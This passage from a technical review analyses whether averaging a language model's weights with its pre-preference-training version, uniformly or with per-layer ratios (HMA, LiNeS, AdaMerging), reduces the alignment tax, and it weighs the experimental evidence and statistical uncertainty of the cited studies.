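So far, both models' votes have counted equally. Lin, Tan and colleagues also analyze the case where one model has the same preferences but larger weights, which make it more confident. Multiplying its selector and classifier by λ makes its votes count λ² times as much after weight averaging. Once λ is above √5, the confident model dominates and much of the benefit of averaging disappears.

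Fine-tuned models tend to be overconfident. On the hardest ImageNet variant, the fine-tuned CLIP was right only 37 percent of the time but had an average confidence of over 70 percent. The chat models that Hu and colleagues tested were also overconfident. If the theory carries over, an even mixture would lean too far toward the aligned model, and a lower mixing ratio would balance the two models better.

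Lin, Tan and colleagues tested this in CLIP by lowering the fine-tuned model's share, in one experiment only in the final classifying layer and in another throughout the network. Changing the last layer alone left average accuracy at 63.0 percent, while changing the whole network raised it to 64.1. They chose the best ratio separately for each test set, which inflates the second figure but makes the lack of any gain from the last layer more convincing. The imbalance evidently wasn't confined to that layer. Training the model from the outset with methods that limit overconfidence raised accuracy further, to 64.9 percent, though these methods also improved the fine-tuned model itself.

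### From one layer to 26

Lin and colleagues apply the theory to preference training by analogy. They treat the older language skills as task *a* and alignment as task *b*, and the starting and aligned models as the models that handle those tasks. They acknowledge that their theory covers a classifier with a single layer of features, while the transformer they apply it to has 26 layers. To extend the theory to more layers, they rely on their view that tasks have more in common in the lower layers, so averaging should help more there than in the upper ones.

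The block experiment agrees with this prediction but doesn't test the reason behind it. Lin and colleagues didn't measure which features either model used in any layer, how many the two models shared (n_o), or whether the same features served both translation and reward. The research they cite for the idea that lower layers learn simpler features examined image networks, though the idea is plausible for language too.

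The theory also requires similar tasks and models that use different features, and these two conditions may conflict in the lower layers. If the lower layers provide general features that every task needs, the tasks may well be similar there, but preference training would probably replace few of those features. Because the aligned model starts out with all the features of the starting model, the number of shared features could then be close to n, where both formulas give almost no gain. The theory favors the lower layers only if preference training changed which low-level features the model uses and both the old and the new features are useful for both tasks.

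Another difficulty is that the block experiment averages only the lower layers. In the voting model, this means averaging the selectors while keeping the aligned model's classifier. If that classifier gives weight only to the aligned model's own features, the old features restored by averaging have no effect. The aligned model's own features still count, but the unshared ones now count half as much as the shared ones. This produces the accuracy in the last column of the table, even when the tasks have the same labels. So under a literal reading of the definitions, averaging the lower part alone brings no gain from diversity.

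The result changes if the upper layers can still use the old features. Suppose the classifier gives equal weight to every feature that either model uses. Averaging the selectors then gives each unshared feature a weight of ½ and each shared one a weight of 1. This is the same ratio as in output averaging, and the gain is exactly the one in Proposition 5.1. The printed formula would then fit the lower-block experiment better than the whole-model averaging for which Lin and colleagues wrote it.

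Real upper layers probably fall between these two cases. The aligned model's upper layers were trained from the starting model's and may still respond to many of the same features. Shiromani's finding that DPO barely moves the weights supports this a little. But those small changes strongly affect the output, so they don't prove that the upper layers still respond to the old features as they did before.

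Small updates also make the choice between the two formulas less important. Lin, Tan and colleagues expand a two-layer network around its pretrained weights and show that output averaging and weight averaging differ only by a term that multiplies the changes in one layer by the changes in the other. When both changes are small, their product is smaller still. If something similar holds in a transformer, averaging weights may come close to averaging outputs, and the correction to Proposition 5.1 may exaggerate the difference in practice. The correction still matters for the theory, because they use the proposition to explain weight averaging.

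The theory is also about choosing the right class from a fixed set, while reward is a score for a whole written answer. Many different answers could please a user, so votes for the right class have no obvious counterpart. The mechanism might carry over to the choice of each next token, where scores from different features do add up, but nobody has derived the gain in reward from it. The theory is therefore a reasonable explanation of the better reading and translation scores, but only a tentative one of the higher reward.

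### Were the lower-layer changes needed at all?

A simpler explanation, which doesn't require diverse features, may be that the starting model's lower layers are undamaged. Training adjusts every weight it can, whether or not the change is needed. Perhaps many of the changes in the lower layers do little for reward but disturb features that the older skills depend on. Undoing them would then restore skill with little loss of reward, and would even raise reward if training had gone too far, as in the two-weight model.

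Some earlier evidence supports this account. Li and colleagues kept most of the gains from reinforcement learning when they froze the early layers. LiNeS, a method that shrinks the update more in lower layers than in upper ones, is based on a similar idea. But Zhu and colleagues got most of DPO's gain by training only the bottom layer, so changes there can matter a great deal. When every layer is trained, the model may depend partly on its lower-layer changes without needing all of them.

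Even the voting model can produce a gain of this kind. Suppose again that both models share one feature that never fails and no weak features, and that the classifier reads only the aligned model's features. Averaging the selectors alone then raises accuracy from 75.0 to 81.6 percent. Accuracy rises because averaging reduces the influence of the weak features that only the aligned model uses, so the reliable feature counts for more. The starting model's weak features contribute nothing, since the classifier can't read them. Averaging here is much closer to undoing unneeded changes than to pooling two sets of voters.

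Both accounts predict that averaging the lower block improves on the aligned model, so Lin and colleagues' report of that result doesn't favor either one. Their predictions differ more as the lower block's mixing ratio approaches 0. If the changes to that block were simply unneeded, the older skills should keep improving all the way to 0, with little loss of reward. If diversity matters, a mixture should do better than either end, because the model lacks the new features at 0 and the old ones at 1.

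Even a peak at a middle ratio would need careful interpretation. Reward could peak there because preference training changed the lower layers too much. The same peak in skill could arise because fully restored lower layers no longer match the aligned layers above them, which does new damage.

Looking at individual questions would give a clearer answer. We could compare three versions of the model that share the same aligned upper layers and have lower-block mixing ratios of 0, 0.5 and 1. On a multiple-choice test, we would count the questions that only the middle version gets right and subtract those that only it gets wrong. Lin, Tan and colleagues made this comparison for CLIP. A clear surplus would suggest that different mistakes were canceling, as in the example of the brown dog. If the changes were merely unneeded, the middle version should mostly get right the questions that at least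 one of the other two gets right, and the surplus should be near zero.

The questions need at least three answer choices. With only two, if both models are wrong, they give the same wrong answer the higher score, so averaging their scores can't make the right answer come out ahead. Most questions in ARC and RACE, which Lin and colleagues already use, have four choices.

As a separate check, we could repeat preference training with layers 1 to 8 frozen and continue until the model reaches the same reward as the model with the averaged lower block. If the two are equally skilled, the changes in the lower layers were unnecessary and we don't need diversity to explain the result. If the averaged model is clearly more skilled, averaging must have given its lower layers something that the starting weights alone don't provide. If the frozen model can't reach that reward, at least some of the lower-layer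 changes were needed.

The closest evidence from language models comes from Hu and colleagues, who mixed a pretrained model with its chat version and found that the mixture beat both on difficult science questions. If mixing only undid damage, the result would be unlikely to beat both models, so each probably contributed something different. This supports the diversity account of averaging in general, but Hu and colleagues mixed the whole network, so their result doesn't show that the benefit comes from the lower layers.

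Both accounts could be partly true, with some lower-layer changes doing nothing useful and others creating features that complement the old ones. The best ratio for the lower layers depends on which account is closer to the truth. If the changes are unneeded, the best ratio is close to 0, and a developer might do better to freeze those layers from the start. If the benefit comes from diversity, the best ratio is somewhere in the middle, and freezing the layers would prevent the new features from forming.

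## How much do unequal ratios gain over a single ratio?

Lin and colleagues report that Heterogeneous Model Averaging (HMA) gave a better trade-off curve than uniform averaging in every comparison of the two. The gains look modest in their charts, which don't list the values. The only numerical results they give for HMA come from a comparison that doesn't include uniform averaging.

### Ratios chosen by hand

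Before learning any ratios, Lin and colleagues set some by hand to see whether unequal ones could help at all. They divided OpenLLaMA-3B into the same lower, middle and upper blocks as before, took base values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for α, and tried three patterns (lower block first):

- (α, α, α)
- (α, α, α − 0.1)
- (α, α − 0.1, α − 0.1)

In these experiments, α appears to be the starting model's share, because values of 0.2 to 0.4 gave rewards close to the aligned model's. This is the reverse of the paper's averaging formula, (1 − α)θ0 + αθ, in which α is the aligned model's share. If so, the pattern (0.3, 0.2, 0.2) gives the starting model a 30 percent weight in the lower block and 20 percent in the other two. This undoes more of the preference training in the lower layers, which we would try based on the block experiment.

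Some of the unequal patterns beat the uniform curve, and some did so on reading, common sense and translation alike. The whole curve is the right comparison because the patterns also differ in their average ratio. The starting model's share in (0.3, 0.2, 0.2) averages about 0.23, so we would expect more reward and less retained skill than with 0.3 everywhere, even if all layers were interchangeable. A mixture above the whole curve has a better tradeoff between reward and retained skill than changing a single ratio can provide.

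The test covers only six unequal mixtures, though. Lin and colleagues plot them over rewards of only 6.6 to 7.0, and the common-sense axis runs only from 54.4 to 55.2 percent. A score of 55 percent on 5,000 questions has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, nearly the full height of that chart. The error in the difference between two mixtures is smaller, because they answer the same questions and mostly give the same answers, but a gain of a few tenths of a point could still be luck. The reading and translation charts cover wider ranges (2.5 points of F1 and 20 of BLEU) and are more informative.

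They also didn't try the opposite pattern, such as (α − 0.1, α, α), which would keep more of the starting weights in the upper layers, so we can't tell whether the gain comes from favoring the lower layers.

### Ratios learned by HMA

HMA replaces these patterns with a search for the block ratios that make the aligned model's high-reward answers most probable, while keeping the average ratio fixed. With three blocks and average values of α from 0.1 to 0.6, Lin and colleagues got a better curve than uniform averaging for models trained with rejection sampling and with DPO. They say the improvement also holds for PPO and list their settings for that search, but they don't plot an HMA curve for PPO.

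The ranges of the charts' axes put an upper limit on the gains. The reading axis runs from 14 to 17.5 for rejection sampling and from 15.5 to 17.5 for DPO. Each curve covers part of that range as α changes, so the gap between HMA and uniform averaging must be a good deal smaller than the range. The common sense axes cover less than two points for either training method.

The comparison on OpenLLaMA-3B may favor HMA because the preference model that scores the mixtures also helped to choose their ratios. Lin and colleagues fitted the ratios to about 2,000 answers drawn from the 5,000 with the highest rewards, whereas uniform averaging uses no such information. Part of HMA's gain could therefore come from fitting one preference model's scores more closely. Their test on Zephyr-7B-β partly addresses this concern, because HMA again had the better curve when they used PairRM to judge the answers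 instead.

HMA also got more tuning than uniform averaging, which has only α to set. Lin and colleagues tried up to ten values of a constant that limits how far apart the ratios can be, and kept the best model. They also tested penalties that hold the ratios near their average. They don't say which scores they used to pick the best model. If they used the scores in the charts, the charts overstate how well HMA would do on new tests.

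The paper never lists the ratios HMA learned, which is a more basic gap. If they were nearly equal, the modest gains would be unsurprising. If they were very unequal, we could check whether HMA kept more of the starting model in the lower layers, as the block experiment suggests it should. HMA's results support using unequal ratios in general but don't show which layers should get which ratio.

### Why more blocks did not help

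Lin and colleagues tested the effect of using more ratios on the model trained with rejection sampling. They divided it into K = 3, 6 and 9 blocks, each with its own ratio, and used average values of α of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. At the same average, more blocks gave more reward but lower reading scores. The trade-off curve became slightly worse as K rose from 3 to 9, although it stayed above the uniform curve.

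They suggest that overfitting is the likely cause. Usually, an overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same kind. Their result is a little different because reward kept rising while reading, a separate skill, got worse. We should expect this from a search based only on high-reward answers. Using nine blocks of about three layers each gives the search more ways to raise reward, and its objective includes nothing to preserve reading skill.

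HMA relies on the fixed average to keep the loss of older skills roughly constant, but this test shows that the average doesn't do that reliably. Two mixtures can contain the same overall share of the starting model and still differ in reading, because some layers matter more for reading than others. With only three ratios to adjust, the search has less room to exploit this, so the advantage of K = 3 may come as much from that limit as from a good division of the layers. The experiments didn't include two or four blocks, so three is only the best of the values tried.

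### The GPT-4 comparison

The numerical results come from Zephyr-7B-β and Zephyr-7B-Gemma, a similar public chat model built on Google's Gemma-7B. Lin and colleagues applied HMA to both with an average α of 0.2, which appears to mean 80 percent aligned weights. They measured alignment by win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as both judge and reference model.

| Measure | Zephyr-7B-β, unaveraged | Zephyr-7B-β, HMA | Zephyr-7B-Gemma, unaveraged | Zephyr-7B-Gemma, HMA |
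|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate (%) | 8.10 | 9.32 | 11.3 | 11.5 |
| Reading (F1) | 37.47 | 38.93 | 41.15 | 42.45 |
| Common sense (%) | 66.34 | 66.55 | 66.3 | 66.4 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 36.55 | 37.23 | 38.09 | 38.71 |

All eight scores rose. In the two models, reading improved by 1.46 and 1.30 points and translation by 0.68 and 0.62, while common sense hardly changed. Because the gains were similar in both models, the reading and translation results are less likely to be due to chance.

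The win rates are much less certain. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so 8.10 percent is about 65 wins and 9.32 percent is about 75. If we treat each prompt as a win or a loss, the sampling error of a win rate near 8 percent is

√(0.081 × 0.919 / 805) ≈ 0.0096

or about one percentage point. For the difference between two independent win rates of this size, it is about 1.4 points, which is more than the gain of 1.22. For Zephyr-7B-Gemma the gain is only 0.2 points, or about two prompts.

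A paired comparison could be more precise, because both versions answered the same prompts, but the strength of the evidence would depend on how many results changed. Suppose HMA gained 15 wins and lost 5. If HMA made no real difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time, so the gain would be fairly convincing. If HMA instead gained 35 wins and lost 25, the net gain would still be ten, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Lin and colleagues give only the overall win rates, so we can't tell which case is closer to what happened. The safest reading is that averaging didn't noticeably harm alignment, which is still useful when the older skills improve.

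But the table doesn't show how much unequal ratios contribute, because it compares HMA only with the model before any averaging. Lin and colleagues say they made only this comparison because their GPT-4 quota was limited. Uniform averaging might have done nearly as well. They recommend α = 0.2 for uniform averaging too, saying it reduces the alignment tax without hurting alignment. In their PairRM chart for Zephyr-7B-β, the reading axis runs from about 38 to 42, so uniform averaging alone could plausibly have raised reading by 1.46 points. Another column for each model, with results for uniform averaging at the same α, would have separated the benefit of unequal ratios from the benefit of averaging.

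### Do the gains hold for newer models and other tests?

All this evidence comes from models with three or seven billion parameters and from older tests of reading, common sense and translation. The HMA results don't show whether unequal ratios protect the coding, math and instruction-following skills that Kim and colleagues tested, or could repair a collapse like the one Yuan found when a model had to reply with a single label.

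A limited search found no tests of HMA, or of any other method with a separate ratio for each layer, on a preference-trained model from 2025 or 2026. Such a test may exist, but the closest later studies each differ from it in an important way.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) used HMA as a baseline in *MoFO*, but after supervised training on math problems, not preference training. MoFO is a training method that keeps the model closer to where it started by changing only a fraction of the weights at each step, the ones that recent steps have pushed most strongly in one direction. For the comparison, they trained Llama-2-7B in the ordinary way and averaged it with the original model, using 15 hand-set combinations of three ratios. The ratios averaged 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. For each average, one combination had equal ratios, two had ratios that rose from the lower block to the upper, and two had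 ratios that fell.

MoFO gave a better trade-off between math and common sense than these mixtures. Chen and colleagues didn't run HMA's search, but their combinations include both increasing and decreasing ratios, so the result doesn't depend on guessing which layers to favor. It also doesn't depend on which model the ratios refer to, because swapping the two models turns every combination into one that is also on their list. For example, (0.05, 0.2, 0.35) becomes (0.95, 0.8, 0.65).

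This qualifies the earlier finding that averaging beats most remedies applied during training, at least when the training is on math. In a related experiment by Chen and colleagues, ordinary math training raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy on GSM8K from 13.7 to 48.4 percent and lowered its average on three general tests from 43.8 to 36.4. MoFO reached 47.1 percent on GSM8K and kept the general average at 40.9. Their comparison with HMA shows little about how equal and unequal ratios differ, because they plot the three equal combinations and the twelve unequal ones together as a single method and give no separate scores.

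*RECALL* (2025) uses much finer divisions, with 33 groups of merging weights for Llama-2-7B-chat. But it combines copies of the model trained on different tasks, so it doesn't test whether unequal ratios can undo the harm from preference training.

Other recent work on newer models, including that of Hu and colleagues, uses a single ratio. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* includes plain weight averaging, LoRA and replay, but not HMA, among its baselines for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after safety training.

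Averaging with one ratio can also fail. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports tests on models that had extensive further training, including Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7B programming model. Averaging it with its base model caused moderate forgetting compared with the coding model alone and restored few earlier abilities. The researchers suggest that the two models' weights may have drifted further apart than is usual in merging research. Averaging may work better after preference training, since DPO barely changed the weights in the models Shiromani studied.

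## Can a simple rule of depth replace the search?

HMA needs a preference model, thousands of scored answers and a search for each new pair of models. The block experiment suggests the simpler approach of always moving the lower layers back furthest, by amounts fixed in advance. Wang, Favero and colleagues (2024) proposed such a rule in *LiNeS* (layer-increasing network scaling). After training, the rule shrinks the model's update most in the first layer and least in the last.

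### A factor that rises with depth

The rule multiplies the update in layer ℓ of an L-layer model by

λ_ℓ = γ + (1 − γ)(ℓ − 1)/(L − 1)

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the factor for the first layer. The new weights are θ0 + λ_ℓ(θ − θ0), so λ_ℓ is simply the layer's mixing ratio. With 26 layers, as in OpenLLaMA-3B, and γ = 0.2, the factors are 0.2 at layer 1, 0.584 at layer 13 and 1 at layer 26. If training moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.80, the rule would set it to 0.56 in layer 1 and about 0.68 in layer 13, and leave it at 0.80 in layer 26.

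The factors average (1 + γ)/2, or 0.6 in this example, so lowering γ both steepens the slope and brings the whole model closer to its starting weights. A test of the slope has to separate these two effects.

### The tests on image models

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a small CLIP model on eight image tasks, including recognizing cars, traffic signs and handwritten digits. For each copy, the task it was trained on was the target, and the other seven were controls for measuring what it had forgotten. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The last three rows show alternative methods that limit changes during training instead of undoing them afterward.

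| Model | Target task | Control tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 48.3 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 90.5 | 38.0 |
| Fine-tuned, then LiNeS | 90.3 | 48.0 |
| Learning rate rising with depth | 90.7 | 46.9 |
| Lower half frozen | 90.4 | 46.8 |
| Only the last block trained | 85.6 | 46.6 |

LiNeS recovered 10.0 of the 10.3 points lost on the control tasks and gave up only 0.2 points on the target. Wang and colleagues chose γ separately for each model, using validation data from both the target and the control tasks, so they knew which skills they were protecting, although tuning a single number leaves little room for overfitting.

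They also reversed the schedule, so that it shrank the upper layers' updates most. At the same γ, both versions shrink updates by the same average factor, so the comparison isolates the effect of the slope's direction. The reversed schedule did worse on both the target and the control tasks.

This test didn't include uniform averaging, but Wang and colleagues included it in another, with 70 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet. They applied factors rising from 0.5 to 1, then shrank the whole update by different amounts to draw a trade-off curve. On average, this curve was better than the uniform-averaging curve on all five sets of unfamiliar pictures. They used the same slope for all 70 models, so the gain didn't depend on searching separately for each model.

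The row with the lower half frozen shows that the lower-layer changes were mostly unnecessary in CLIP, since the model reached almost the same target accuracy without them. But a model with only its last block trained still lost 1.7 points on the control tasks, so changes near the top also cause some forgetting.

The exact shape of the schedule seems to matter less than its direction. When merging models trained on different tasks, Wang and colleagues compared a straight line with two curves, one rising fastest in the lower layers and the other in the upper layers. With eight tasks and a simple sum of the updates, all three shapes scored between 73.8 and 74.2 percent, against 69.7 percent for the best single factor. With 20 tasks, the shapes' scores differed by about two points, but all still beat the single factor.

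For the eight-task merge, AdaMerging and a similar method called aTLAS use gradient descent to learn a separate ratio for each layer and task. Averaged over the tasks, their ratios were also close to the line used by LiNeS, although neither method has a built-in preference for upper layers. This is good evidence that ratios should rise with depth in CLIP, but the average could hide tasks that need a different pattern.

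Crisostomi found that interference between the tasks' updates was highest in the first transformer layers and decreased with depth, which may explain the slope in merged models. The alignment tax is a slightly different problem, because preference training produces a single update that damages older skills, whereas a merge combines several updates that conflict with one another.

### From images to language

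The results for language models are less clear. T5, an older design, has one stack of layers that reads the input (the encoder) and another that writes the answer (the decoder). When Wang and colleagues shrank the updates to the decoder's lower layers, a fine-tuned T5 kept its target score and improved slightly on control tasks. Doing the same in the encoder lowered the target score, so they applied LiNeS only to the decoder in their later T5 tests.

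This makes it hard to predict what the rule would do in a chat model, which usually has one stack of layers that both processes the input and generates the output. T5's lower decoder layers work with text that the encoder has already processed. A chat model's lower layers may be most like T5's encoder, where the rule did harm. The fine-tuned T5 models also did better on the control tasks than the pretrained model, so the experiment had no overall forgetting to repair.

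LiNeS did help when Wang and colleagues merged T5 models trained on different tasks. On a set of seven tasks, it raised the average score of a simple merge from 71.9 to 76.4. With a more elaborate merging method and 11 tasks, it left the score unchanged at 67.5.

The LiNeS paper's only test on preference-trained language models used LLaMA-2 7B and summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers trained two versions of one supervised model with PPO, one to write summaries people prefer and the other to write summaries faithful to the original post. They then combined the two updates in varying proportions to trace a trade-off curve between the two rewards. Applying LiNeS to the combined update improved the curve throughout.

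But this version of LiNeS did not shrink anything. The general form of the rule is

λ_ℓ = α + β(ℓ − 1)/(L − 1)

where α is the factor for the first layer, not the mixing ratio used elsewhere, and β is the total rise. Wang and colleagues set both to 1, citing computational reasons. The factors then run from 1 in the first layer to 2 in the last. The lower layers keep their full update, and the upper layers move up to twice as far from the starting model as the combined update would take them.

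The higher rewards may therefore come from a larger update rather than from the slope. PPO's usual drift penalty limits the update, so extending it in the same direction could raise reward regardless of which layers are scaled. Multiplying every layer's update by 1.5, the average of the LiNeS factors, would have tested this, but Wang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

They did make a similar comparison for image models. Averaging 70 fine-tuned ImageNet models gave 79.99 percent accuracy. Enlarging the averaged update equally in all layers raised this to 80.17 percent, and enlarging it more in the upper layers raised it to 80.47 percent. Equal enlargement achieved more than a third of the gain. We don't know what share it would achieve for the summaries.

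The LLaMA test also measured only the two rewards, not translation, reading or any other older skill. It is evidence that unequal factors can help combine two kinds of preference training, but not that they reduce the alignment tax. Enlarging the upper layers' updates could even increase the tax.

Anyone trying the rule on a chat model should also check which factor it applies to the weights outside the numbered layers. The example code published with LiNeS gives all of them the first layer's factor. In a language model, these would include the output matrix, which sits above the top layer and so, by the rule's logic, should get the largest factor.

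### Protecting the lower layers during training

In *Layers Matter*, Moser, Anwar and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical argument for protecting lower layers. They study continual learning, in which a network learns a series of tasks and tends to forget the earlier ones. A common remedy, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), adds a penalty for moving weights away from the values they had after the previous task. The penalty is larger for weights that mattered more to that task. Moser and colleagues ask how strong it should be in each layer.

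Their argument starts from a network that has finished learning the old task, so that its loss on that task is at a minimum. A small change Δ in the weights then raises the old loss by about

½ΔᵀHΔ

where H, the Hessian, is a matrix describing how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If we ignore interactions between layers, this splits into one term per layer, and each term is at most

½ s_ℓ‖Δ_ℓ‖²

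Here ‖Δ_ℓ‖ is how far the layer's weights moved, and s_ℓ is the curvature in the direction where the old loss rises fastest. A layer that moves by 0.1 can raise the old loss by up to 0.5 if its curvature is 100, and by up to 0.005 if its curvature is 1. Moser and colleagues conclude that each layer's penalty should be proportional to s_ℓ.

This favors the lower layers only if their curvature is higher. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, s_ℓ was 3,167 in an early stage and 23.5 in the final layer. Several other pretrained networks were also most sensitive near the input, so Moser and colleagues recommended protecting early layers strongly and letting later ones change more.

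The assumptions are rough. For real weight changes in ResNet-50, the terms within layers made up only about half of the full expression, so interactions between layers matter. The upper limit was also hundreds of times larger than the value it was meant to bound. This limit may help to rank layers, but it doesn't predict how much a network will forget.

Moser and colleagues first tested the recommendation on a small image network trained from scratch on ten tasks in turn. Halving the penalty from each layer to the next raised average accuracy from 57.2 to 59.8 percent. But the network forgot less with equal penalties or with stronger protection for the upper layers, so the gain came from learning new tasks more easily. The schedule also cut the average penalty to about a third, and the equal penalty it beat was the weakest they had tried, so a weaker equal penalty might have done as well.

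A test on larger pretrained image networks was better controlled. It used lower learning rates in the lower layers, down to about a tenth of the usual value at the bottom. In a network pretrained on labeled pictures, final accuracy rose from 91.35 to 91.80 percent and forgetting fell from 5.83 to 4.37 points. Schedules that protected the lower layers more also did best at all three overall learning rates tested, so the gain wasn't just due to slower training.

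But the curvature measurements don't explain this success. That network was most sensitive near the top, at the eleventh of its 12 transformer blocks, so according to the theory, the opposite slope should have worked better. A second network with the same design but different pretraining was most sensitive at the bottom, yet protecting its lower layers more didn't improve it. Moser and colleagues point out that most of the second network's layers were about equally sensitive, which could explain why it didn't improve, but not why the first network did.

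Moser and colleagues also tested BERT, an older language model, on five text-classification datasets in sequence. Its most sensitive part was at the bottom, where the model converts tokens into lists of numbers. Penalties proportional to the measured curvature gave slightly more forgetting and lower accuracy than equal penalties (72.2 percent versus 72.8). They attribute the lack of a gain to BERT's layers differing less in sensitivity than those of most image networks. The result gives no reason to expect a large gain in language models.

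A penalty during training, like freezing, lets the other layers adapt, whereas averaging afterward does not. Suppose reward is highest when a lower weight and an upper weight add up to 1, and both start at 0. Ordinary training might move each to 0.5. If we then shrink the lower weight's change to a fifth, the total falls to 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. If we instead hold the lower weight at 0.1 during training, the upper weight can rise to 0.9, and the total reaches 1.

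Such compensation is not always an advantage, because the larger change in the upper weight may damage an older skill. The two approaches had similar results in the CLIP table, where the rising learning rate was 0.4 points better on the target task and LiNeS was 1.1 points better on the control tasks. For preference training, Lin and colleagues found that averaging beat weight penalties, but their penalties treated all layers alike, so the result doesn't show how a depth-weighted penalty would compare.

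### Hand-set schedules in merging tools

People who merge chat models also set ratios by depth, often by hand. *BlockMerge Gradient*, a script for Llama 1 and 2 models, takes a short list of ratios and interpolates linearly between them across the layers. The list 1, 0.5, 0 uses only the second model at the bottom, an even blend halfway up and only the first model at the top. One example in the script's instructions mixes one chat model into another at 90 percent in the bottom layer and reduces that share to zero a third of the way up.

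Arcee AI's *mergekit*, a toolkit for merging language models, offers the same feature and accepts separate lists for attention and feed-forward weights. An older description of *mergekit* credits the BlockMerge script as the inspiration. A developer could apply LiNeS with γ = 0.2 in such a tool by raising the aligned model's ratio from 0.2 to 1 across the layers and lowering the starting model's ratio from 0.8 to 0.

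People choose schedules that run in different directions. One published *mergekit config* blends an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B with a pretrained one. From the bottom layers to the top, the pretrained model's share is 0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 and 1 for the attention weights, and 1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 and 0 for the feed-forward weights. The two shares add up to 1 at every listed point, so the schedule as a whole favors neither model at any depth. The feed-forward schedule runs in the same direction as LiNeS, and the attention schedule runs in the opposite direction. The config comes with no test results, so it doesn't show whether either direction works.

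*Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) also reports the best results from a different shape, in this case when merging a specialist model with a safety-aligned one. The aligned model's share was 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from the bottom layers to the top, which keeps the aligned model at both ends and the specialist in the middle. The pattern comes from common practice in open-source merging. The aligned model was not trained from the specialist, so the best pattern for restoring old skills could be different.

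Two studies of merging suggest that a rule based only on depth is too crude. *LARV* (2026) tested several such rules, including one that rose from 0.5 to 1.5 in 12 steps. The gains were mild and often inconsistent across image networks, while a rule based on measurements of each layer helped on all of them. *Sens-Merging* (2025) compared language models specialized in chat, math and code. The chat model was most sensitive at layer 10 and the math model around layer 15, while the code model had two peaks in sensitivity. In a 32-layer model, LiNeS with γ = 0.2 would keep only 43 percent of the update at layer 10, which could weaken the model's chat ability if that layer matters most for chat.

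### Does the rule agree with HMA?

The patterns that Lin and colleagues set by hand had their highest α in the lower block. This agrees with LiNeS if α is the starting model's share, as seems more likely, but contradicts it if α is the aligned model's share.

Even on the second reading, the hand-set patterns and LiNeS match only in the direction of their change with depth. The hand-set ratios differ by just 0.1 between blocks, while LiNeS with γ = 0.2 goes from 0.2 to 1. The pattern (0.3, 0.2, 0.2) also moves the upper block a fifth of the way back toward the starting model, whereas LiNeS leaves the top layer unchanged. The hand-set patterns are closer to uniform averaging with a slight slope than to LiNeS as Wang and colleagues used it on CLIP.

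A fixed rule can also fail when preference training changes the model in an unusual place. In Zhu and colleagues' models with only the bottom layer trained, LiNeS with γ = 0.2 would remove four fifths of the update, as would uniform averaging with a ratio of 0.2. HMA's search might avoid this because it checks how probable the model's high-reward answers remain.

We could test the depth rule directly without new training. From the same starting and aligned models, we could build three mixtures, with ratios that stay at 0.8 in every layer, rise with depth from 0.6 to 1, or fall from 1 to 0.6. All three have the same average, so any difference would come from the slope. Repeating this at other averages would give three trade-off curves to compare with HMA's. If the rising schedule matched HMA, developers could skip the search. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report this comparison,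 so the depth rule, though well supported for CLIP, is untested as a remedy for the alignment tax.

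## Can per-layer ratios be found from task data or from measurements of the model?

LiNeS gives the same ratios to every model with the same number of layers, although the layers that matter most seem to vary between models. Other methods fit the ratios to the specific models being averaged, either by searching for ratios that do well on example tasks or by calculating them from the models' weights or activations. Researchers built nearly all of these methods for purposes other than keeping skills after preference training, such as combining specialist models or shortening a model's reasoning.

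### Tuning the ratios on example tasks

In *AdaMerging* (2023), Yang, Wang and colleagues merged copies of CLIP, each fine-tuned on a different image task. The merged weights in layer ℓ are

θ_pre,ℓ + λ_1,ℓ T_1,ℓ + … + λ_K,ℓ T_K,ℓ

where θ_pre,ℓ stands for the pretrained weights, T_k,ℓ for the update from task k, and λ_k,ℓ for the share of that update to keep. With only one task, λ is simply the layer's mixing ratio.

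The search needs example inputs but no correct answers. It adjusts the shares by gradient descent to lower the entropy of the merged model's predictions,

H = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_C log p_C)

where p_c is the probability the model gives to class c. Entropy is low when nearly all the probability is on one class. An even split between two classes has an entropy of 0.69, and a 90–10 split has 0.33. Across their eight tasks, Yang and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy also tended to have lower loss (the rank correlation was 0.87).

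Most of the benefit came from letting the share vary by layer. With one share for all tasks and layers, the merged model averaged 69.1 percent on the eight tasks. One share per task raised this to 71.1 percent, and one share per task and layer raised it to 80.1 percent. The separate fine-tuned models, each tested on its own task, averaged 90.5 percent.

But a model can be confident and wrong. Although AdaMerging usually improved average accuracy in tests on noisy pictures, with one kind of noise its accuracy on satellite images was 30.8 percent, compared with 49.1 percent for a single shared coefficient. Confidence could be an especially poor guide after preference training, since the chat models Hu and colleagues tested were badly overconfident. Lowering entropy might therefore push every ratio toward the aligned model just because that model is more confident.

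Lin and colleagues tried a version of AdaMerging to mix OpenLLaMA-3B from before preference training with the same model from after it. They used labeled reading-comprehension data to tune 26 ratios, one for each layer, and kept the average ratio at 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. The resulting mixtures did poorly on common sense, which they show in a chart without listing the scores.

As an invented example, suppose a model has two blocks. Using the aligned model's lower block reduces the reading score by 4 points and the common sense score by 1, while using its upper block reduces reading by 1 point and common sense by 4. If the losses grow in proportion to the mixing ratios, a ratio of 0.5 in both blocks reduces each score by 2.5 points. A search that measures only reading, with the average ratio fixed at 0.5, will set the lower block to 0 and the upper block to 1. The model then loses 1 point on reading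 but 4 on common sense. With 26 layers, a search has many more ways to preserve one skill while harming another.

### Skills that nobody listed

Developers could include every skill worth keeping in the search for ratios if they could list them all and had data for each. The alignment tax makes this difficult because preference training can damage almost any ability the model had before. Lin and colleagues point out that some abilities, such as learning a new task from examples in the prompt, have no obvious training set.

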